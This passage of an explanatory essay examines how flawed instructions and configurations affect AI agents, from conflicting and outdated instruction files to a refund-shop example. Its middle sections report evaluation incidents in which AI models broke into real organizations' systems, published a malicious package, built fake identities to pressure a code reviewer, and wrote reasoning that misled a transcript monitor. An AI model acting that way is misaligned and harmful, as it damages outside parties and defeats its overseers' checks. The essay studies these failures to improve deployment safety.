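Most of these problems waste context. If a line in AGENTS.md sets two-space indentation and a formatter already applies it, the line uses a few tokens but does no other harm. Some of the articles argue that clutter also makes the model overlook important rules. Dos Santos and colleagues ran no agents, so evidence for that claim, or for a link to unsafe acts, has to come from experiments.

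### Too many instructions

Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because models follow longer files less well. McMillan (2026) tested this in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The CLAUDE.md file told the agent to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit, and a program checked whether it did.

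The agent complied in 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% of functions with files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, respectively. Neither the file's length nor the rule's position in it had a detectable effect. More worryingly, the agent skipped a trivial rule about a third of the time whatever the length. Compliance depended much more on the task, ranging from 84.4% for building a button to 45.1% for reworking an existing sidebar, and it tended to fall as a session went on.

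The number of rules has a much clearer effect on whether models follow them all. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as avoiding a certain word or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 93.8% of its essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. None of the other models did so in more than 2% of essays with 80 rules.

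Some of this decline is arithmetic, since more rules mean more chances to break one. If Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as it followed each of 10, and breaking one rule did not affect the others, it would have met all 40 in about 77% of essays (0.938 to the fourth power). It actually met all 40 in 23.8%, which implies that it followed each rule about 96% of the time, down from 99% with 10 rules. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives a partial explanation, which is that longer lists of instructions contain more pairs that are hard to satisfy together.

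McMillan's and Eliav's results are compatible if the risk depends on how many rules apply to the same piece of work. All of Eliav's rules applied to one essay, while most lines in a 500-line CLAUDE.md have nothing to do with the function the agent is writing. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, forty rules about refunds are a bigger risk to the refund shop than a long file that is mostly about other things.

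Eliav's figures do not show which rules a model drops first. The order matters because losing the rule about staff approval could cost money, while losing one about paragraph counts is harmless. Servers do not have this problem, because a server with hundreds of settings reads the last as reliably as the first, though that many can confuse the administrator.

### Two rules that conflict

When a server has two values for one setting, the software follows a fixed rule, such as keeping the value from the later file. An administrator who doesn't know the rule can find it with one test.

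A model has no fixed rule for choosing between contradictory instructions. It produces text one token at a time, and software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. If one instruction favors asking staff and another favors paying, both continuations can be fairly probable, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. A small change in the customer's wording or in an earlier tool result can also shift the probabilities.

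An agent given contradictory instructions may favor one over the other. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas with equal authority, and the models frequently favored one of the two. When asked directly, they often recognized that the instructions were incompatible, but they rarely mentioned it while doing the task. *ConInstruct* (2025) found the same gap between detecting a conflict and acknowledging it. A deployer therefore can't conclude that the instructions are consistent just because the agent reports no conflict.

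Even the companies that build agents write conflicting instructions. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, analyzed the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as they stood in February 2026. These prompts belong to the harness, but they are the same kind of text as a deployer's instructions. In Claude Code's prompt, Mason labeled 21 places where instructions interfered with one another:

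- Four were direct contradictions. A general section told the model to "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a to-do list, while the instructions for saving and submitting code said "NEVER use TodoWrite".
- Thirteen repeated a rule in slightly different words.
- The other four were unclear priorities or unstated dependencies between sections.

Gemini CLI's prompt required a sentence of explanation before every tool call but also prohibited routine narration of tool use and limited replies to fewer than three lines.

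The TodoWrite contradiction is less serious than the capital letters make it look, because a careful employee would read the specific ban as an exception to the general rule. Mason analyzed only the text, so it is unknown how often any of these conflicts changed what an agent did. The paper also reports 152 findings that language models produced, but according to a correction from October 2026, nobody recorded a human verdict on each one.

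The thirteen repeated rules may matter more in the long run. Their copies agree today, but anyone who edits one copy and forgets the others will create a contradiction. Long files give more opportunities for this, and about 13 of the 16 files in which dos Santos and colleagues confirmed a conflict were at least 200 lines long. In one, from the Inkline project, new components belonged in `packages/ui/components` according to one section and in `packages/components` according to another.

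A contradiction doesn't always change behavior. In one of McMillan's experiments, one file required a kind of comment that a second file prohibited. The agent added the comment in 64.1% of functions with the ban and 63.7% without it. Perhaps the ban made little difference because the requirement was more specific and came with a reason. McMillan tested only one pair of rules, and a more evenly matched pair could produce a different result.

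### Rules that the project has outgrown

An instruction can also conflict with what it describes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were first saved. It also cites a survey in which a checker flagged 23.0% of 356 public repositories for references to code that no longer exists.

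Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, as might happen after a team changes its practice and forgets to update the file. They then asked Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

Claude Code told the user about the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, while Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's tests then failed. This is the clearest evidence that an outdated instruction can lead an agent to damage working code, although the damage was confined to test copies.

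Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the text reaches the model. The harness delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, as a defense against prompt injection, so the model follows the outdated line. To test this, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code precedence over documentation and requiring the agent to report any disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, reported the conflicts in every run, and never rewrote existing code.

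The sentence works only if the code is right. A team might decide to store prices as whole cents and write the new rule before converting the old code. It would want its agents to follow the new rule, but with this sentence in place, they would probably keep writing prices in the old format.

Outdated commands and file paths resemble a familiar server error, a path that points to nothing. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three real outdated instructions from active projects and analyzed 732 runs in which the instruction was left outdated, corrected or removed. In one project, pyflow, AGENTS.md still gave the old location of a test folder that the developers had moved. The agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs.

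The command found no tests, but the agents had passed its output through `tail`, which shortens long output, and the shell reported that `tail` had succeeded. As a result, Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own repair tested nothing in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated line. The agents usually noticed and found the right folder, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. None of them corrected AGENTS.md, so the next agent would make the same mistake.

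A server that cannot find a file usually fails until someone corrects the path. An agent can search for the file and carry on, which helps the person waiting for the result but removes the failure that would have prompted a correction. In pyflow, this added only about two tool calls per run for Sonnet 5.5. A check that appears to succeed without checking anything would be more serious if nobody reviewed the work afterwards.

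### Requirements that nobody wrote down

When an administrator leaves out a server setting, the server uses a default. That default may be unsuitable, but it stays the same until the vendor changes it, and the manual usually lists it. An AI model also fills gaps in its instructions, but nobody can look up how it will fill them.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the answers also met the other 10. They counted a requirement as guessed if at least 98% of answers met it.

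The models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) guessed the unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. They did best on formatting requirements (70.7%) and worst on conditional ones (22.9%), such as a weather warning that only some trips need. This is a problem for safety rules because many of them are conditional, for example "ask staff if the refund is over $50" or "stop if this is the live database".

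A new version of a model may also fail to guess a requirement that the old version guessed correctly. When Yang and colleagues switched between versions of the same model, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. The three models they tested are now old, and o3-mini, the only reasoning model among them, guessed unstated requirements more often than Llama did. Current models probably guess better still, but a deployer who relies on a guess cannot know whether the next version will make the same one.

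Stating every requirement in a prompt can make a model follow them less reliably. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met an average of 98.7% of requirements stated individually. When a prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out requirements that the model meets anyway, while continuing to test for them. This is sensible for tone and layout, but harder to justify for a rule that prevents a large loss, because even a rare failure matters and stating the rule adds only a few words.

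In those tasks, the model could only write. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, provide the best evidence that missing details in a request lead to unsafe actions. They gave coding agents 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, in isolated test environments. For each kind, they wrote 32 versions of the request, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, the target and the possible consequences. The agents could act without asking for approval.

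The agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they should have, in 27% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Among only the runs in which they acted, the rate was 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract gives this higher range as a share of all runs, which overstates how often the agents made these errors.

The most damaging omission was failing to name the target. In runs where the agents acted, they acted on a wrong target 9.6% of the time when the request named the target exactly and 75.1% of the time when it was as vague as "the old one". Signs that a mistake would be serious made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or live ones.

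Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about four runs out of ten, and DeepSeek-V4 in fewer than one in fifty. How often an agent asked also depended on the harness. One OpenAI model asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

These figures are limited because the models were mostly small and the gaps were in users' requests, not in instruction files. An instruction file can fill such a gap in advance, for example by naming the only database the agent may change. The file can also be too narrow. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that an email-screening agent could be less safe with partial instructions than with general ones.

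### Whether instruction files help at all

If models guess many instructions and follow the rest imperfectly, a deployer might wonder whether to write an instruction file at all. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without one. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written their own files.

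Instruction files written by developers raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4% on average, and files generated by a model lowered it by 0.5% to 2%. Neither change was statistically significant. Generated files increased the cost of a task by 20% or more and developers' files by up to 19%, because the agents ran more tests and read more of the project. The revised version of the study does not support the conclusion that instruction files tend to reduce success, although some later papers, including McMillan's, describe the study that way. The evidence on cost is mixed, since Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a comparison of 124 code changes in which agents with an AGENTS.md finished faster.

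The agents generally followed the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. An instruction file can therefore change what an agent does without changing how many tasks it completes.

This limits what the study can show about safety. A rule such as "never run the tests against the live database" would not help an agent fix more bugs, and a benchmark of bug fixes would not measure the harm the rule prevented. The results are a good reason to leave out descriptions of the project that the agent can find for itself, but not to leave out a prohibition that it cannot infer.

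### A refund agent with two limits

In December, the owner of the refund shop raises the maximum refund allowed without staff approval from $50 to $100, to save time over the holidays. An employee changes `refund_limit_usd` to 100 and adds a second instruction file, but nobody edits the first one.

```
AGENTS.md
For a refund over $50, ask a member of staff and wait for approval.

holiday.md
For a refund over $100, ask a member of staff and wait for approval.
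```

In January the owner wants the $50 limit back, but the employee forgets about both changes. `holiday.md` is now out of date and conflicts with `AGENTS.md`. It also lacks an end date for the higher limit, which would have prevented the trouble.

A customer then reports that an $80 lamp arrived broken. Read literally, the two rules are compatible, because an agent that asks staff about the lamp breaks neither of them. But the second rule also implies that a refund under $100 needs no approval, and a model could reasonably take the newer-looking file as a replacement for the older one. What happens to the money depends on the structured limit too:

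| Structured limit | Model follows the $50 rule | Model follows the $100 rule |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Asks staff | Requests the refund, and the payment program holds it |
| $100 | Asks staff | Pays $80 at once |

Suppose the model follows the $100 rule in three cases out of ten. An employee who tests the agent with one $80 request has a 70% chance of seeing it ask staff for approval and missing the problem. Ten such tests would all look right only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). If 200 customers ask for refunds between $50 and $100, the agent will pay about 60 without the approval the owner wants.

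If the two limits were instead two values for the same structured setting, each in its own settings file, the harness would always use the value from the file with higher precedence. That value might well be the wrong one, but then every $80 refund would go through without approval, and a single test would expose the error.

The shop should first set the structured limit back to $50, which protects the money whichever rule the model follows, and then delete `holiday.md`. It could also add an instruction to apply the lower limit when two files conflict. Xu and Wu's result suggests this might work, but they tested conflicts between a file and code, not between two files.

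A more durable fix is to remove the number from AGENTS.md, which could say only that if the payment program holds a refund, the agent should tell the customer that staff will review it. The shop would then have one number to change each season. But AGENTS.md would no longer provide a backup if the program failed to hold a refund. When an employee misspelt the name of the limit, the agent asked staff about the $120 coat only because of the $50 rule in AGENTS.md. Keeping one number is still better for a limit that a program can enforce, provided the shop checks after every change that the program holds a $51 refund.

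## Instructions that misdescribe the environment

Most of the text the refund agent reads tells it what to do, but one line describes where it is working: "This is the live shop. Refunds move real money." The model relies on that line to judge the consequences of its actions. If the line is false, the agent can follow every rule in AGENTS.md and still do harm.

Researchers who study server misconfiguration would classify an instruction that misdescribes the environment as an inconsistency between a setting and its environment. They found that settings outside the system under study often cause problems. When a firewall blocks a port that a server needs, connections fail and somebody investigates. But a model with a false description of its environment usually keeps working, and may interpret later observations to fit that description.

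### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. To measure what the model can do, Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released models. The tests are therefore safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

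An outside company, Irregular, built some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's prompts stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were online. In seven runs, Claude models entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth from January.

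| Model | Runs | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The run used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
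| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered the system of an unrelated organization | The model recognized a real company and stopped |

PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

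The open network was the most serious configuration error, but Anthropic describes several other weaknesses in the setup:

- None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag.
- The fictional company in the Opus 4.7 exercise shared its name with a real website.
- The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it.
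- In the January run, the command for abandoning the task did not work because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness.

The broken abort command was a latent error that made no difference until a model tried to stop. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. It recognized this and tried to abort eight times during the run. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to get the flag. If the network had been closed, these four weaknesses would have spoiled some test results but harmed nobody outside.

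Nobody noticed these incidents while they were happening. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. On July 23, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began to review 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to contact had not detected the intrusions.

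The AI agents that Anthropic used for this search missed a set of transcripts. The company came across these transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and found the January incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged ones. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

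An open network causes no failure that an evaluator would notice, so this error, like the overly broad permissions described earlier, could last for months. It also affected more than one customer. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which then hacked a real target. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the runs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

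### Anthropic's two diagnoses

On July 30, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had acted on a false premise that Anthropic had supplied. Test environments often include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a system is real. The models kept to the task of finding the flag, and the most recent model stopped when it recognized a real company.

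The same report also contains evidence against the model. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. Anthropic also wrote that a human participant going to the same lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. The test proposed at the start was whether a careful new employee with the same text would have done what the deployer wanted. Under that test, Mythos 5 was at fault as well as the configuration.

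In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the company's system was real and continued anyway, so the case against it holds regardless of what the prompt said about the internet.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* already described two alignment issues alongside the failure of operational security. The September assessment gave them these names:

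- **Biased reasoning** is interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing.
- **Recklessness** is continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

In September, Anthropic also withdrew its July claims about what the models believed, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' statements. It had based those claims on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, in which Mythos 5 regularly called the internet a simulation.

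Both diagnoses come from Anthropic, which trained the models, wrote the prompts and hired the partner. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR had not finished when Anthropic published its revision, so the second diagnosis was no more independent than the first.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

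Much of the support for the revision comes from resampling experiments. Anthropic edited the record of a run up to a chosen point and had the model continue from there many times. If the model takes the same harmful action regardless of the edit, the edited evidence probably did not cause it. For continuations of several steps, another Claude model simulated the tool responses. A language model then judged whether the harmful action had recurred.

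| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target is real | The model says the target may be real in about 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but goes ahead in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | It never uploads the package by the original route, but looks for a simulated one in 22% of reruns |
| Internal research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | It never stops, compared with 5.5% of reruns without the edit |
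| Internal research model | Permission to quit if the environment has failed | It always quits within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing that the company has existed for years | It acts against the company in about 67% of reruns instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access is not permitted | It acts in about 23%, nearly always just reading |
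| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | It never acts |

The Mythos 5 results count most against the July diagnosis. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, stronger evidence that the target was real should have made it go ahead less often. That evidence changed what the model wrote, but its actions stayed about the same.

A separate test suggests that the model could recognize the evidence when it had no task to finish. Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run, one at a time, and the instances judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

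The experiments don't show that the false prompt was harmless. For Mythos 5, Anthropic edited the turn just before a decision or inserted a new one. This added evidence against the false statement in the prompt but left the statement in place. The earlier record also contains the model's own decisions, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model may partly be continuing what it has already started. Measuring the effect of the false statement alone would require correcting the prompt and rerunning the exercise from the beginning.

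The deciding factor for Opus 4.7 was permission. When asked during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the exercise's network could reach it. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization, the model answered every time that it had none. A person might reason the same way, but would be expected to ask about authorization sooner.

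These results suggest that the missing statement of scope was important. In July, Anthropic had suggested that a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but that may be too optimistic for long runs. In another experiment, Anthropic took the record of the Mythos 5 run, which had more than 1,800 actions, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

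A statement at the beginning could still work better than this suggests, because it might prevent the model from starting on the wrong plan, whereas the reminder had to interrupt one already under way. But a deployer shouldn't assume that one sentence in a prompt will keep influencing the model through a day and a half of work.

The working exit made the largest difference for the internal research model, which had spent about 50,000 tokens trying to determine whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica. When Anthropic offered it a way to quit, the model always quit soon after its target disappeared, and it quit in 40% of reruns from the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real. A deployer can add a working exit without changing the model. The result also suggests that the broken abort command probably contributed to the January incident,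 although Anthropic has not tested this with Opus 4.6.

The most hopeful evidence in July had come from the same model, which stopped without being asked. When Anthropic resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others, but its stopping in the original run was at least partly luck.

### How much depends on the model

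Anthropic next built a simulated exercise with the same kind of trap, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. The rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 12%.

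The absolute rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every run with severe harm, the model also correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The comparison between models is more useful, although Anthropic warns against relying on their exact order. Under similar conditions, some models did severe harm several times as often as others, so the choice of model matters.

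Anthropic identified one probable contributor to Mythos 5's behavior, though it found no single root cause. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practiced on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without this training, a decision it now calls a mistake, because employees found that version more usable and the company worried that the training made the model lazy.

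Faulty configuration may also have contributed during training. In some of Mythos 5's exercises with simulated websites and applications, setup flaws made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes responded by fabricating data or bypassing logins, and justified this by noting that the environment was simulated. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its training and became rarer as training went on, so they are weak evidence that faulty configuration was a cause.

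Newer models are not necessarily safer. In September, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Upgrading the model to compensate for a loose configuration could therefore increase the risk.

A model's false belief about its environment can also mislead the monitor meant to catch it. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled it too. The monitor flagged about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed.

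A different safeguard, Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that this is partly because the classifier is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. The classifier should allow such activity during an exercise on a closed network, but not when it reaches a real company.

### An incident with deliberate internet access

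The UK institute also had an incident that month, though it had made no mistake about the network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise run 122 times across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task, aimed at real people and organizations. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

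AISI deliberately gave these agents internet access, so the access was not a misconfiguration in the sense used here, but it was broader than the task needed. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. AISI also gave the agents no specific instruction to stay away from real people, which it had not thought clearly necessary for models with safety training.

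In several runs, the setup again included a wrong description, this time a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the task's limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward transgressive solutions, which fits the internal research model's behavior after its target vanished. But some agents went beyond the task even when their prompts contained everything they needed, so the misconfigured prompt can't explain all ten runs.

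The attack went ahead even though the model identified the internet as real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning about the site that hosted the project: "GitHub is genuinely real". The model still concluded that the developers there were part of the test scenario. A correct statement about the network would not have corrected this mistake about the people.

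*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to study this reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. These findings, from a separate institution, support Anthropic's second diagnosis.

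AISI detected its incident much faster than Anthropic detected its own. The activity began on July 25, general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. But AISI's monitoring flagged the activity only after the agents had contacted real people, and the institute has since said it will add monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they run.

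A setup error can also distort a test's result without harming anyone outside the test. The misconfigured prompt in July made a solvable task look impossible, so runs with that prompt could understate what a model can do. If an evaluator accidentally gave a model extra access at the start, the result could overstate the model's abilities. The size of the overstatement would depend on whether the model could have gained that access anyway.

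### Necessary and sufficient causes

A cause is necessary for a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would produce the harm by itself. Distinguishing necessary from sufficient causes resolves much of the disagreement between Anthropic's two diagnoses.

The open network was a necessary cause of the four incidents. In September, while stressing the models' faults, Anthropic still wrote that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This also follows from how agents work, since an agent cannot reach an outside system without a network connection, whatever its other settings.

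Internet access alone was not enough to cause the failures. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, agents with internet access stayed within the task. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone in every rerun that included the operator's prohibition, even though the company was still reachable. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs cannot be used to calculate a comparable rate, because Anthropic does not say in how many of them Claude had internet access, only that it might have.

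The models' behavior was also a necessary cause. If Mythos 5 had stopped when it wrote that publishing the package might be a real attack, no outside system would have installed it. An incident can have several necessary causes, so a configuration error doesn't excuse a model's bad reasoning, or vice versa.

It is less clear whether the false sentence about the internet was necessary. It probably mattered most for Mythos 5 and the internal research model, which kept returning to the idea of a simulation. It mattered less for Opus 4.7, which recognized the company as real. The early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated and treated the machines it found as part of the exercise. AISI's incident shows that models can behave similarly without a false statement about the network.

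Isolation also cannot prevent every incident of this kind. These four incidents required an open network, but OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. AISI (2026) nevertheless argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right standard for evaluators, because they run tests to find out how a model will behave.

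A necessary cause is not always an error. AISI's incident could not have happened without internet access, but AISI allowed that access deliberately, even though the choice turned out badly. Anthropic's open network was also a necessary cause, but it was unintended, which makes it a misconfiguration. In a count of agent failures, the four incidents would belong with those in which a configuration error was a cause, not those in which it was the only cause found.

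Google DeepMind's separation of misalignment from mistakes is hard to apply to such cases. Anthropic and its partner made a mistake, and the models behaved badly in the situation it created. Neither the mistake nor the behavior alone would have harmed an outside organization. A deployer can usually do more about the mistake than about the model's behavior. Anthropic can retrain Claude, but a company that pays to use the model can only choose what to tell it and what it can access.

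### A refund agent that takes the live shop for a test

Suppose an employee of the refund shop wants to try out some new wording in AGENTS.md. The employee copies the configuration, connects it to a copy of the order records and changes the description of the environment, but forgets the payment credential:

```yaml
# refund-agent-test.yaml (invented example)
environment: "This is a test copy of the shop. No real money moves."
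refund_limit_usd: 50
payment_credential: vault/payments-live
```

Each line is acceptable alone. The description would be right with a test credential, and the credential would be right in the live shop.

| Description | Credential | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Live | The shop works as intended |
| Test | Test | The trial works as intended |
| Test | Live | Trial refunds pay out real money |
| Live | Test | Customers hear that their refund is on its way, but no money arrives |

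The employee invents 200 complaints, each about a real past order worth $30. In 120 of them, the customer reports that the item arrived broken, so a refund is correct under the shop's rules. In the other 80, the item arrived late or the customer no longer wants it, and the agent should refuse those refunds.

A model that makes no mistakes refunds the 120 orders and refuses the rest. Every payment is below the $50 limit, so the payment program immediately sends $3,600 to real customers. Because the credential is wrong, the refund agent does harm by carrying out its assigned task correctly, whereas Anthropic's models had to go beyond their assigned target to do harm.

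A more reckless model, told that no real money moves, might lose the shop more by approving doubtful claims just to see whether the refund tool works. Mythos 5 reasoned similarly during a training exercise, when it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's payment card without clear authorization, on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. If the refund agent approves half of the 80 bad claims, the shop loses another $1,200. The total loss is then $4,800, all of which requires the live credential and only $1,200 of which also requires the model's recklessness.

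The agent may see signs of the error, for example if the payment company marks each reply with `mode: live`. A careful model would stop at the first such reply and ask, so the shop would lose only $30. But Mythos 5 went ahead about as often when the evidence suggested a real target as when it did not, so the shop should not count on the model to notice. Given how Opus 4.7 responded to a clear prohibition, an explicit rule to stop at any reply marked live would probably help more. A model could still lose track of the rule after many refunds.

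The employee can remove the inconsistency by changing either line. Correcting the description to say the shop is live might make a reckless model more careful with the 80 bad claims, but the agent would still pay the 120 good ones because the invented complaints look genuine. Replacing the live credential with a test credential prevents every real payment, even if the description is wrong or the model ignores it.

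## Changes to a configuration that was working

Several of the refund shop's errors began with an edit to a configuration that had been working. An employee mistyped a key, raised the limit for the holidays, or copied a file and forgot to change the credential. A configuration that has run for months may still contain hidden errors and overly broad permissions, but it has handled the shop's ordinary requests many times. Once somebody edits it, that record no longer applies to the version in use.

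*Fail at Scale*, an article about outages at Facebook, reports that the site was more reliable on weekends, on holidays and during performance reviews, when employees made fewer changes. Lighter traffic could explain the improvement on holidays but not during performance reviews, which don't affect how many people use the site.

It is less clear that configuration changes are riskier than code changes, since they could turn up in many incidents just because they are common. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) rejects this explanation and argues that companies release configuration with less care than code. At Salesforce, for example, many systems automatically released changes in stages, but engineers had to stage changes to the DNS systems by hand.

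*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how companies respond to incidents, describes a company where a configuration change could reach the whole world in seconds, while a code change took hours or days, partly because it went out one region at a time. The speed is useful when the company is responding to an attack and wants a new setting everywhere at once, but it also means a mistake reaches every region before anyone has seen its effects.

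### How Facebook releases a change

Tang and colleagues (2015), in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, describe a process for thousands of configuration changes a day. A change goes through these steps:

1. An engineer edits a source file under version control, and a compiler generates the configuration from it. The compiler also runs validators, which are checks that engineers have written for particular settings.
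2. The change goes through the same review as a code change.
3. If the change affects the products users see, automatic tests run in a sandbox.
4. In a canary release, a few live servers use the new configuration while the rest keep the old one. The first phase might cover 20 servers and the second a cluster of thousands.
5. If the canary servers stay healthy, the change reaches hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds. If they do not, the canary tool restores the old configuration.

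The canary release takes about ten minutes. Engineers define "healthy" in advance. For instance, they might require the share of users who click on something to stay within a set percentage of the share on the old servers. Canary servers handle real traffic, so they can reveal errors that a small sandbox misses.

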